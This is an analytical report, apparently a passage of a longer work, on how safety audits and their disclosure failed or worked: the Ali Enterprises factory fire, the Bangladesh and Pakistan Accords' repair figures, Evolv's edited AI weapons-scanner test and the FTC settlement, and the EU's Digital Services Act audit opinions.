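The MBTA has since built a dashboard of track defects and sends weekly data to its executives. The Federal Transit Administration checked both before agreeing to close the matter (FTA, 2024). The state auditor's evidence ends in December 2022, a year before those checks finished, so it cannot show whether the dashboard has led to faster repairs.

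## Factory fire safety in Pakistan and Bangladesh

A fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people on 11 September 2012. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a respected certificate for good working conditions, and the company that issued it refused to publish its audit report. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on the workers of five garment factories, killing at least 1,138 people. Clothing brands and unions responded with a scheme that publishes each factory's defects and the progress of repairs.

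### Who inspected Ali Enterprises

The certificate, SA8000, covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York organisation, created it in 1997. An interviewee in Type Investigations' *The factory oversight industry protects profits not people* (2020) says the certificate almost guarantees orders.

SAI left factory inspections to auditing firms accredited by a sister organisation, SAAS. The Italian firm RINA was responsible for auditing Ali Enterprises but subcontracted the work to a local firm, RI&CA. According to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, SAAS had not accredited RI&CA, which approved an unusually high share of the factories it audited. The audits took place in June and July 2012. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified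 Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* mentions two inspectors.

RINA issued the certificate on 20 August without ever visiting the factory. For two years it had supervised its subcontractor by phone and at meetings outside Pakistan, according to *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013), a critical report by the American union federation AFL-CIO. As at Jensen Farms, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Pakistan's government made this conflict of interest worse by offering to cover the cost of an audit only if the factory obtained the certificate.

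### Exits, windows and alarms

After the fire, federal investigators reported that the building had no fire alarms and that both second-floor exits were permanently locked. The windows had grids on them. An illegal wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

RINA would not release the audit report, so it is hard to establish what the auditors had recorded about any of this. In March 2013 it wrote that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. In a statement reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA says that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. This could be true of the exits, since anyone can lock a door in seconds, but it is a poor explanation for an illegal mezzanine.

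The factory may also have deceived the auditors. Survivors said they had to lie to them about working conditions or be fired. One worker, Aleem Ahmed, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, SAI itself reported after the fire that the auditors had missed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to some areas. That refusal should have been enough to hold up the certificate, because an auditor can't certify a building's exits without access to all of it.

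The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had relied on other audits. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm re-audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. Yet nine months later the building had no alarms. Without the audit reports, an outsider can't tell whether the auditors closed findings without good evidence or overlooked the lack of alarms, or whether the factory removed equipment after they left.

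The workers knew which doors were locked, but they could not compare this with the auditors' findings. According to *Responsibility Outsourced*, the auditors and their clients treated the findings as confidential property and did not share them with workers or government regulators, even after the fire. Campaigners identified KiK as a buyer from clothing labels in the debris, but when labour groups asked SAI which other brands bought from the factory, SAI also cited confidentiality.

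In December 2012, SAI's board banned the subcontracting of audits in Pakistan. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA later refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its auditing.

### Why the exits matter even though the fire was arson

A Pakistani court found that the fire was arson. A factory auditor could not be expected to predict that, but can check whether people would be able to get out of a burning building, whatever started the fire.

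Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, simulated the fire on a computer for ECCHR, a human rights organisation. ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* concludes that a few more exits, accessible stairways and clearly marked escape routes would have saved many lives. *Building Chronicles*, written in Critical Muslim by someone who worked on the simulation, adds that a working alarm would have allowed far more people to escape. The simulation was not neutral, since ECCHR submitted it to a German court hearing a claim against KiK. Its main conclusion is still easy to accept because the investigators found locked exits and no alarms.

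### How the Bangladesh Accord works

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh came into force in May 2013 with 43 brands from 13 countries, according to IndustriALL, one of the global unions that signed it. Kalpona Akter, who leads a Bangladeshi garment workers' federation, says in PRI's *'Just a respite'* (2021) that the unions wanted a legally binding agreement because self-monitoring had failed to make workers safer. Later agreements have replaced the original one, but the procedure is much the same:

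1. Engineers working for the scheme inspect the factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and now also inspect its boilers.
2. The factory and the brands that buy from it draw up a corrective action plan. It lists the repairs, with deadlines that depend on how severe the findings are.
3. The scheme publishes the inspection reports, the plan and the factory's progress online.
4. Engineers return to verify the repairs and look for new hazards. They now do so every four to five months, compared with eight months previously, according to RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report October 2025* (2025).
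5. The brands must pay prices that allow the factory to operate safely, and must stop buying from any factory that refuses to do so.

Textile Focus reports that labour groups that witnessed the agreement call these duties of the brands, and the power to enforce them in law, vital to the model. The scheme could fine or expel a brand that broke the rules. By 2021 nearly 200 factories had lost their contracts because of poor safety, according to *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end* (Paton, 2021).

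A factory that refuses to install a fire alarm can therefore lose its customers even if it has finished everything else on its list. The inspectors of the Fern Hollow Bridge had no similar penalty to impose when the city ignored their recommendations.

### Looking up one factory

Anyone can search for a factory on the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page. The entry for Roar Fashion Ltd. appears to show 1,530 workers, a progress rate of 92% and a plan that is "behind schedule". Just Style explains that a plan counts as behind schedule if even one item has passed its final deadline, so a factory can have this status despite a high progress rate.

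The unfinished 8% of repairs might involve only missing signs, or it might include the fire alarm. The label "behind schedule" means that at least one repair is late. To find out which, the reader has to download the corrective action plan and check the deadlines of the unfinished items. The initial inspection report, which shows what the engineers found, is also available.

A brand's purchasing manager could use the plan to ask when the alarm will be working. A worker could use it to check whether a fire exit listed as repaired opens, and could report a locked one through the scheme's complaints mechanism. Such checks and reports might have helped at Ali Enterprises, where auditors spent only a few days in a building that the workers saw all year, but only if the workers could complain without losing their jobs.

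### What the 81% leaves out

The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, now carries out the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories up to 30 June 2026. Engineers had verified corrections for 81% of these findings. The council also gives a higher figure that includes repairs factories say are ready for verification.

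| Type of finding | Findings | Verified as corrected | Verified or ready for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Structural strengthening | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression, such as sprinklers | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The overall correction rate is an average, so it can hide a low rate in a small category of findings. Alarms and suppression systems together account for only 4% of the findings. If factories had corrected none of these, the overall rate would be about 79% instead of 81%. The engineers have verified 92% of electrical findings as corrected, which raises the average. Electrical findings must make up roughly 40% to 50% of the total for the overall rate to reach 81%, since the rates for fire and structural safety are 69%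 and 74%.

The same pattern existed in 2017. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports that overall progress was 80% across more than 1,600 factories, and that 94.8% of factories had removed lockable gates that could trap workers, but only 31.3% had fully installed and tested their fire detection and protection systems. Removing a gate is easy, but to install an alarm system a factory has to design it, get the drawings approved, order the equipment and have engineers test it.

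By January 2023, factories had corrected 91.32% of the findings from initial inspections, but only 53% of those on fire detection and 63.5% of those on fire suppression. The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* takes these figures from an analysis by the CPD, a Bangladeshi think tank. The number of factories that had completed all their corrections rose from 326 in January 2021 to 500 two years later. The scheme has since changed how it calculates progress, so the 2026 figures are not evidence that factories have gone backwards.

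Since January 2026, at the request of the Accord's steering committee, the council has produced quarterly reports with separate rates for the items most likely to save lives. This is partly a response to the objection that a single percentage hides the hardest repairs. In the three months to June, the overall rate rose from 80% to 81%, while the verified rate for fire alarms rose from 54% to 55% and the rate for suppression stayed at 52%.

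The International Accord's website gives a total of 297,126 findings up to 30 September 2026, nearly twice the council's total for June, although both report 81% progress. The difference is far too large to have arisen in three months. The website's total may include findings that the council's leaves out, such as those on boilers or at factories that have left the scheme, but the website doesn't explain what it covers.

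### Boilers and the power to shut them down

The original Accord did not cover boilers, which the government inspected. One of its factories, Multifabs, later had a fatal boiler explosion. By then the factory had completed all its fire and structural renovations except the sprinklers, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. A progress rate close to 100% would have been accurate, but workers could not have learned anything about the boiler from it.

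The council has now inspected 3,128 boilers, but the overall rate of 81% can't include them. If it did, the remaining findings would need an average rate of about 93%, which is higher than the rate for any of the other categories. Adding the boiler findings would lower the overall rate to

(0.81 × 156,325 + 0.13 × 23,871) ÷ (156,325 + 23,871) ≈ 72%.

This makes the boilers look worse than they probably are. Routine follow-up inspections began only in June 2025, and factories say most of the repairs are ready for inspection. Still, the council is right to publish the two rates separately.

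The council reports that engineers found critical defects in 641 boilers. Engineers have verified repairs to 51% of these, while 36% are temporarily out of use and 13% have been shut down permanently. That accounts for all of them, so by the council's figures no boiler with a known critical defect is running unrepaired. The Nimrod fleet had no equivalent restriction and kept flying while hazard H73 was open.

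### Cost and foreign control

Some factory owners object that they have to pay for repairs while their customers keep prices low. Ripon Bhuyan, a garment exporter, says in BenarNews' *Safety reforms in Bangladesh garment sector risk ‘losing momentum’* that renovation costs 60 lakh (6 million) taka per factory, and that wages have gone up but the price of clothes has not. The article converts this cost to $5,448, but 6 million taka was worth about ten times as much, so one of the figures must be wrong.

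The agreement requires brands to pay enough for safe production. If they push prices down anyway, a factory may have to choose between repairs it can't afford and losing its customers. Some factories have also had direct help. In a testimonial on the International Accord's page *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, a factory that could not afford a fire detection and protection system says the Accord covered 75% of the cost and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. This single testimonial, published by the scheme itself, doesn't show how common such help is.

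Bangladeshi manufacturers also disliked having foreigners tell them what to do. Miran Ali, vice president of their main association, welcomed the move from a "regime of foreigners" to a more national system when the RMG Sustainability Council took over. The brands and unions had always intended to hand the work to a Bangladeshi body. Labour groups, brands and factory owners each have six of the 18 seats on the council's board, so the owners can't outvote the other two groups combined.

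Labour groups had the opposite worry. In 2021 Akter warned that the industry would return to monitoring itself without a new binding agreement. The parties signed one that year, but by April 2025 labour groups were warning that factory safety risked "backsliding into disaster", according to a summary of Chua's *Bangladeshi Factory Safety Monitor Admits Work is ‘Not Without Its Challenges’* (2025). The council's rates don't show whether this warning was right, because they measure repairs and not how the council treats a factory that resists.

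The rates also can't show how many lives the scheme has saved. To estimate this, researchers would have to compare fires and injuries at the covered factories with those at similar factories elsewhere. Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, told Paton that the Accord "made genuine on-the-ground improvements". The thousands of verified repairs support his claim, but they don't measure how many accidents occurred.

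### The agreements in 2026

Many factories remain outside any such scheme. According to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*, 800 to 1,000 factories had not been visited by any of the three inspection programmes set up after Rana Plaza. In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka, killed at least 16 people. International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025) states that, to the organisers' knowledge, the premises were not part of the scheme.

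The brands and unions extended the model to Pakistan in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. The Pakistan Accord includes independent inspections, repairs, safety training and a complaints mechanism. Its current version took effect on 1 January 2026 and will renew automatically until the end of 2029, according to FashionUnited's *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety*. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reports that by 31 August 2026 the accord covered 452 factories with about 520,000 workers, its engineers had carried out 454 initial inspections, and workers had submitted 780 cases to the complaints mechanism.

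The Bangladesh agreement, which covers 2.8 million workers, has a less certain future. It expires on 31 December 2026. In September, the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal, and hundreds of factories still had hazards to correct.

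## The AI weapons scanner that scored 2.84 out of 3

A public list of what a weapons scanner misses could help an attacker, unlike a list of defects in a garment factory, which helps the workers. Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, gave this risk as its reason for keeping part of a test report private. In March 2022 it announced that its scanner, Evolv Express, had scored 2.84 out of 3 in a test by a university centre. The full report became public that autumn and showed that the evaluators had given the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting knives.

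### What Evolv promised

Schools, hospitals and stadiums use Express to screen people at the entrance. People walk through at an ordinary pace without emptying their pockets. Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), by a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Software then compares each object with the "signatures" of known weapons. If one matches, the scanner alerts a guard, who searches the person. The AI is supposed to distinguish a gun from the keys and laptops that would set off an ordinary metal detector.

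BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, as saying that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website and told buyers that its Express scanner could screen 3,600 people an hour and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

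### The test in Columbus

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, runs "operational exercises" in which evaluators from the industry rate security products. It publishes the results to help venue managers decide what to buy. It tested Express in October 2021 at Lower.com Field, a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio.

The evaluators rated each item from 0 to 3, on a scale that Evolv Technology explains in its press release. A product scores 0 if it fails a requirement, 1 if it partially meets it, 2 if it meets it but the evaluators recommend improvements, and 3 if it meets it and they recommend none.

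IPVM, a security equipment research firm, obtained the full report and more than 1,000 pages of related documents through a public records request. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, IPVM received the full report by mistake, and the university later refused to give NBC a copy.

| Subject | Public report (25 pages) | Full report (52 pages) |
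|---|---|---|
| Ferrous metal detection | 2.7, an average of eight items | A separate result for each of the eight |
| Knives | No separate score | 1.3, with a comment that the scanner could not detect every knife |
| Micro-compact pistols | No separate score | 92% detected, which was below the criterion |
| Telling customers about the results | Nothing | Evaluators recommended "full transparency" |

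The full report included some good results. Express detected many types of gun every time. NBC mentions two missed micro-compact pistols, which is consistent with a test of about 25 passes. IPVM argues that an ordinary metal detector would have caught virtually all of the guns.

But the public scores were misleading about the scanner's weaknesses. Evolv's press release lists 13 scores, and the lowest is 2.3, for the sound of the alerts. A venue manager who read the list would have thought the alert sound was a bigger problem than knife detection.

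### Eight items and one average

If the eight items in the ferrous metal category carried equal weight and averaged 2.7, their scores added up to 8 × 2.7 = 21.6. Without the 1.3 for knives, the other seven averaged

(21.6 − 1.3) ÷ 7 = 2.9.

If Express had detected no knives and scored 0, the category would still have averaged 20.3 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5, and NCS4 counts a score of 2 or more as meeting the requirements. A second score of 0 would have lowered the average only to about 2.2. So a buyer could not have used the category score to rule out a complete failure on knives.

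Counting knives more heavily would not have solved the problem. Even if knives had made up half of the category, the average would have been (1.3 + 2.9) ÷ 2 = 2.1, which still counts as meeting the requirements.

The overall score of 2.84 was even less informative, because it gave the same weight to items that had little to do with finding weapons. IPVM lists several that earned perfect scores, such as letting users see the scanner's settings and e-mailing them after an alert. A red icon that appeared on the guard's tablet when the connection failed counted as much as the ability to detect knives. "Visual Indicator" and "Function", which together counted twice as much as knife detection, required little more than working lights and basic software.

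If the exercise had 40 items, a score of 0 for knives instead of 1.3 would have lowered the overall score by 1.3 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.03, from 2.84 to 2.81. A score of 2.8 instead of 2.3 for the beeper would have made up more than a third of that loss.

### Was the knife detection rate 53% or 58%?

IPVM says that Express detected 53% of the knives, while NBC says 58%. BBC News reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. This supports NBC's figure, since 14 detections out of 24 is 58%, and no whole number of detections out of 24 gives 53%. IPVM's figure may be an average of the rates for different knives or include passes that the BBC left out.

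The difference hardly matters with so few passes. Even if the 24 passes had been a random sample, 14 detections would have been consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 76%. They were not a random sample, and Express missed some kinds of knife every time, so the overall rate depended on which knives the testers brought. Like the category score, it hid complete failures.

### Who set the criteria and edited the report

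IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how Evolv and NCS4 prepared the test and the report. (It dates the test to October 2022, but this must be a slip, because NCS4 published the results in March 2022.)

NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the criteria in July 2021. Evolv wrote the first draft and delivered the final version the day before the test. An NCS4 director thought the list was "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding things that the company often showed in demonstrations. Doing that fills a test with items the product is sure to pass. The knife requirement specified no detection rate, so the evaluators had no pass mark to apply. NCS4 had set far more detailed knife requirements when it tested a scanner from a competitor, Patriot One.

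Evolv also paid for the test. A draft service agreement names it as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs told IPVM that such a test cost about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. None of this appeared in the public report, and Evolv called NCS4 a "fully independent third party". Jensen Farms and Ali Enterprises also paid their auditors, but neither is known to have written the audit criteria or edited the report.

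NCS4 circulated its draft report in December 2021. An Evolv executive replied that the results "appear lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts, and the two organisations split it into a public and a private version. Using tracked changes, Evolv's staff deleted the knife score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. They also changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will produce false alerts". The public version omitted the evaluators' advice to be fully transparent with potential customers.

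NCS4 did refuse one request. The day before publication, Evolv's chief marketing officer, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete the 2.3 for audible alerts, and NCS4 kept it. But it removed a 2.0 that Evolv had called "a bit low", for a feature that shows the effect of changing the sensitivity. NCS4 told IPVM that the evaluators had not observed this feature adequately, but it had written in its first draft that they had observed it, and had included ratings from all three of them.

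### What NCS4 and Evolv answered

NCS4 said that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments, and that it had not altered individual ratings, "including those Evolv identified as low". It also said that its report recorded observations and was not research, because an operational exercise lacks the controls needed to validate a product. This is a reasonable description of the exercise, but it undermines Evolv's advertising, which presented the results as "third party validation".

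Loof said that Evolv had never asked for changes to the scores. That is hard to reconcile with her own request to delete one, although she might distinguish between deleting a score and changing it. Her main argument was that publishing the details would provide "a blueprint of how to get around the security screening process", and she said that experienced security professionals agreed. She added that Evolv had not hidden the results from buyers, because customers and prospective customers could read the full report if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

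The security argument is serious, and no one needs to publish a list of the knives that got through. An attacker who knew exactly what the scanner missed could choose a weapon accordingly, and every venue using it would be less safe until Evolv fixed the problem.

But the argument applies to only part of what Evolv removed. BBC News published the knife score and the share of missed passes without saying which knives the scanner had missed, and NCS4 could have done the same. Publishing the advice to be transparent with customers would not have helped an attacker. Evolv also mentioned knives in public when it suited the company, listing them in its press release among the weapons behind the score of 2.7.

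Evolv could reply that an attacker can learn where the scanner is weak from even a bare 1.3, and that some students leave a knife at home because they think the scanner will find it. That is true, but a head teacher who also thinks the scanner will find knives may drop other precautions. The head teacher's mistake seems more dangerous than the students' because it affects everyone in the school.

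Giving every buyer the full report in confidence before they signed a contract would meet most of these objections. Under Evolv's arrangement, buyers had to know that a fuller report existed and ask the seller for it. Some customers were satisfied with what Evolv told them. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman), a school security director in Madera says the company was open about the scanner's limitations. The article warrants some caution because the publisher's affiliate held Evolv shares. Evolv did not answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the knife results.

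A confidential report also keeps its findings from the people who walk through the scanner. A school board that has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to tell parents why it is keeping bag searches or why it rejected the scanner. It would be better for the tester to send the full report to every prospective buyer and publish a score for each type of weapon without detailing what got through. Auditors of AI companies face a similar choice when they decide what to redact.

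### The stabbing in Utica

The school district of Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools for $3.7 million in March 2022, the same month NCS4 published its report. On 31 October, a student at the city's Proctor High School stabbed an 18-year-old schoolmate several times with a knife he had carried past the scanners. The victim survived with wounds to his head, neck, back and hand.

BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* says the knife was over 9 inches long, while the FTC says 7. Superintendent Brian Nolan said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Bob Cardillo, a school board member, blamed the settings and told WOUR, a local radio station, that the problem was "not necessarily the machine". He may have been partly right, since users can raise the sensitivity. But the scanner in Columbus had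 also missed knives, and IPVM reports that NCS4 had tested it at one of its highest settings.

School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Gizmodo, citing the FTC, reports that this was double the previous rate. If half of all students set off an alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 of them every morning, and the scanner would lose most of its advantage over a metal detector.

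The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept Evolv's in the other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them. Staff there later found three more knives, all because somebody had reported them. Evolv changed its website slogan from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". The victim has sued the company, which broadly denies his allegations, according to Good Morning America.

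### Missed weapons and false alarms

A more sensitive scanner misses fewer weapons but raises more false alarms, so its miss rate and false alarm rate each mean little alone. Alarm rates vary widely across three sets of results from places that used Express.

| Place | Scans | Alarms | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 30 days in 2024 | 2,749 | 118 false alarms (4.29%) | 12 knives, no guns |
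| Schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, seven months | 145,460 | 33,515 (23%) | 123 |
| 27 high schools in Baltimore | 14,000 each morning | About 30% | None in one school year, then one BB gun |

New York's rate may be lower than the others because subway passengers probably carry fewer laptops and binders than students do, and because the police may have used a less sensitive setting. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police published only four sentences about the pilot. They did not say how long each screening took, how many officers it needed or how many passengers refused. According to CBS News, Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that such scanners would become "a norm".

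In Dorchester County, guards dealt with about 272 alarms for every weapon they found, mainly because weapons are rare. If one student in 1,000 carries a weapon and a quarter of the others set off an alarm, even a scanner that detects every weapon will produce about 250 false alarms for each real one. Guards who find a laptop 250 times in a row may become careless. Cera and Koppelman describe a case in Pittsburgh in which the scanner flagged a student's gun but the school failed to confiscate it.

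None of these results shows how many weapons the scanner missed, because guards normally search only the people who set it off. Baltimore's school officials think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, because the scanners find so few. They may be right, but a scanner that missed every weapon would produce the same record. The same problem affects the figure from Prince William County, where the number of knives and similar weapons found in schools fell by 72% after Evolv's scanners arrived.

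Schools could learn more by sending staff through unannounced with test weapons and recording how many the scanner detects at the setting they use every day. They could also search a random sample of the people who do not set it off. Some customers already run their own tests. Rio Rancho Public Schools in New Mexico says its security staff regularly check the scanners' accuracy and that the results have exceeded expectations. The security director in Madera had police officers walk through with a range of weapons and was satisfied, though he said some small knives could get through on less sensitive settings.

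### The FTC's case

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 and announced a settlement at the same time. It alleged that the company had made false or unsupported claims that its scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless objects and saved labour. The FTC cited the Utica stabbing. It also alleged that Evolv had advised schools to install conveyor belts so that staff could divert laptops and similar items by hand, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

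The complaint also concerned the NCS4 report. As Ferguson summarises it, Evolv called the tester fully independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. The complaint therefore treated the way Evolv presented the test as a possible deception, separate from Evolv's claims about the scanner.

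A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about weapons detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv can therefore still advertise a good result from a sound test, although EFF, a digital rights group, read the order as a ban on all such claims. Evolv would struggle to use another exercise like the one in Columbus, because the order requires evidence from methods that professionals accept as accurate, and NCS4 says that its exercises do not validate products.

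Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. It said that the FTC had questioned its past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order restricts Evolv's claims without limiting what it sells. But the complaint also criticized the product itself, alleging that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

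Evolv also had to let schools cancel contracts from 1 April 2022 to 30 June 2023, unless the school had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added others later. Utica had bought its scanners in March 2022, apparently days or weeks too early to qualify. The qualifying contracts brought in only about 4% of Evolv's recurring revenue. One commissioner, Holyoak, objected even to this limited right because she thought the law under which the FTC had sued did not allow the agency to rewrite contracts.

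### Sales and evidence since the settlement

Few customers seem to have left. Soon after the settlement, school districts in Columbus, Louisville and Mobile, Alabama, said they would keep the scanners. A sheriff's office in Tennessee said it would look at other technology before spending more on Evolv's.

Sales have continued to grow. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, with growth in education, healthcare and its newer bag-screening products. Northwestern University's new football stadium also uses Express, according to a company announcement, *Evolv Express elevates security at New Ryan Field*. Sales don't measure how well the scanner detects weapons, since customers may value the shorter queues even if they know that it misses some knives.

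Independent evidence has grown more slowly. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection systems have prevented shootings in places such as schools, though most of the article concerns cameras that detect visible guns, which work differently from Evolv's scanners. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv has also had to correct its claims that the British government had tested its technology, and it told the BBC that it made the change to "better reflect the process taken".

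NCS4 still offers the exercises, and its current *Operational Exercise* page describes them as a service to the products' makers. According to the page, NCS4 bases the criteria on each company's stated capabilities and lets the company review the draft. IPVM says that NCS4 started calling the exercises a service only after IPVM questioned it. Members of NCS4's network can get the reports.

In January 2026, Baltimore's Public Safety Committee questioned school officials about their scanners, which had cost more than $5 million under a contract with no competing bidders. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the committee's chair, Mark Conway, cited the FTC's allegations and raised concerns about missed weapons as well as false alarms. The committee planned to review the contract.

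## European audits of large online platforms

The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. They may redact sensitive details, but they can't withhold a bad result the way Evolv withheld its scanner's score for knives. In the 2025 round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but a single breach is enough for a negative opinion, even if it is only a missing summary of a policy document.

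The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires these audits. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress and Google Search. These services must explain their moderation decisions to users, protect minors, and disclose the main factors their recommender systems use to choose what each user sees. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Software does much of the moderating and recommending, so auditors have to judge automated systems as well as company procedures.

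### How one negative conclusion decides the opinion

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation. The conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "negative" if it did not, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.

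Article 8(6) of the regulation then determines the overall opinion:

- It is positive if every conclusion is positive.
- It is positive with comments if at least one conclusion is positive with comments and none is negative.
- It is negative if at least one conclusion is negative.

Suppose an auditor examines five platforms, each with 60 obligations.

| Conclusions | Obligations met | Overall opinion |
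|---|---|---|
| 60 positive | 60 | Positive |
| 59 positive, 1 positive with comments | 60 | Positive with comments |
| 59 positive, 1 negative | 59 | Negative |
| 30 positive, 30 negative | 30 | Negative |
| 39 positive, 1 positive with comments, 20 with no conclusion | 40 known | Positive with comments, if one reads the rule literally |

One platform met 98% of its obligations and another met half, but both received a negative opinion, because any breach that the auditor considers material makes the whole opinion negative. The audits do not classify breaches by severity, unlike British electrical inspections, which use codes, and the American nuclear regulator, which uses colours.

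The last row shows a gap in the rule. If an auditor cannot reach a conclusion on an obligation, the regulation requires an explanation in the report, but Article 8(6) does not specify how the missing conclusion affects the overall opinion. This gap matters because auditors have often declined to reach a conclusion.

The auditor can recommend corrections, each with a timeframe, for every conclusion that isn't fully positive. In an audit implementation report, the platform describes what it has done or will do, or explains why it will not follow a recommendation. The platform publishes the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website.

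### The first two rounds

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, published the most detailed count in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The 2024 figures below come from its percentages.

| Round | Services | Negative | Positive with comments | Positive | No overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 2025 audit reports on the pornography site Stripchat and on Snapchat did not state an overall opinion, so KPMG worked one out for each from the separate conclusions. The result was positive for Stripchat and positive with comments for Snapchat. Temu and XNXX should also have been in that round but had not published a report by December 2025. Platforms were still publishing third-round reports on 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and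 Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the first of them.

Auditors have not consistently applied Article 8(6), under which a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every audit in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. That should have produced 18 negative opinions, but KPMG counted only 16. The other two services received no overall opinion, although the unfinished parts of an audit cannot change a negative result.

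KPMG says that X received no negative conclusions in its 2025 audit, but that the auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against these services, had so many investigations open. (Elsewhere KPMG names Stripchat and Snapchat as the only platforms without negative conclusions, which conflicts with its account of X.) For Facebook and Instagram, open investigations instead led the auditor to give no overall opinion.

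The share of negative conclusions varied far more than the overall opinions did, from none at Stripchat to 23% at Wikipedia. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every obligation in that article, so a single failure could count several times in the 23%.

### What "negative" still tells a reader

A negative opinion means the auditor found at least one material breach during the year. It doesn't show how many there were, how serious they were, or whether the platform has since corrected them.

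It also barely responds to improvement. Between the two rounds, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of negative overall opinions only moved from 84% to 83%. Simple arithmetic explains why. If each of 60 obligations has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance that a platform avoids all of them is

0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 0.024,

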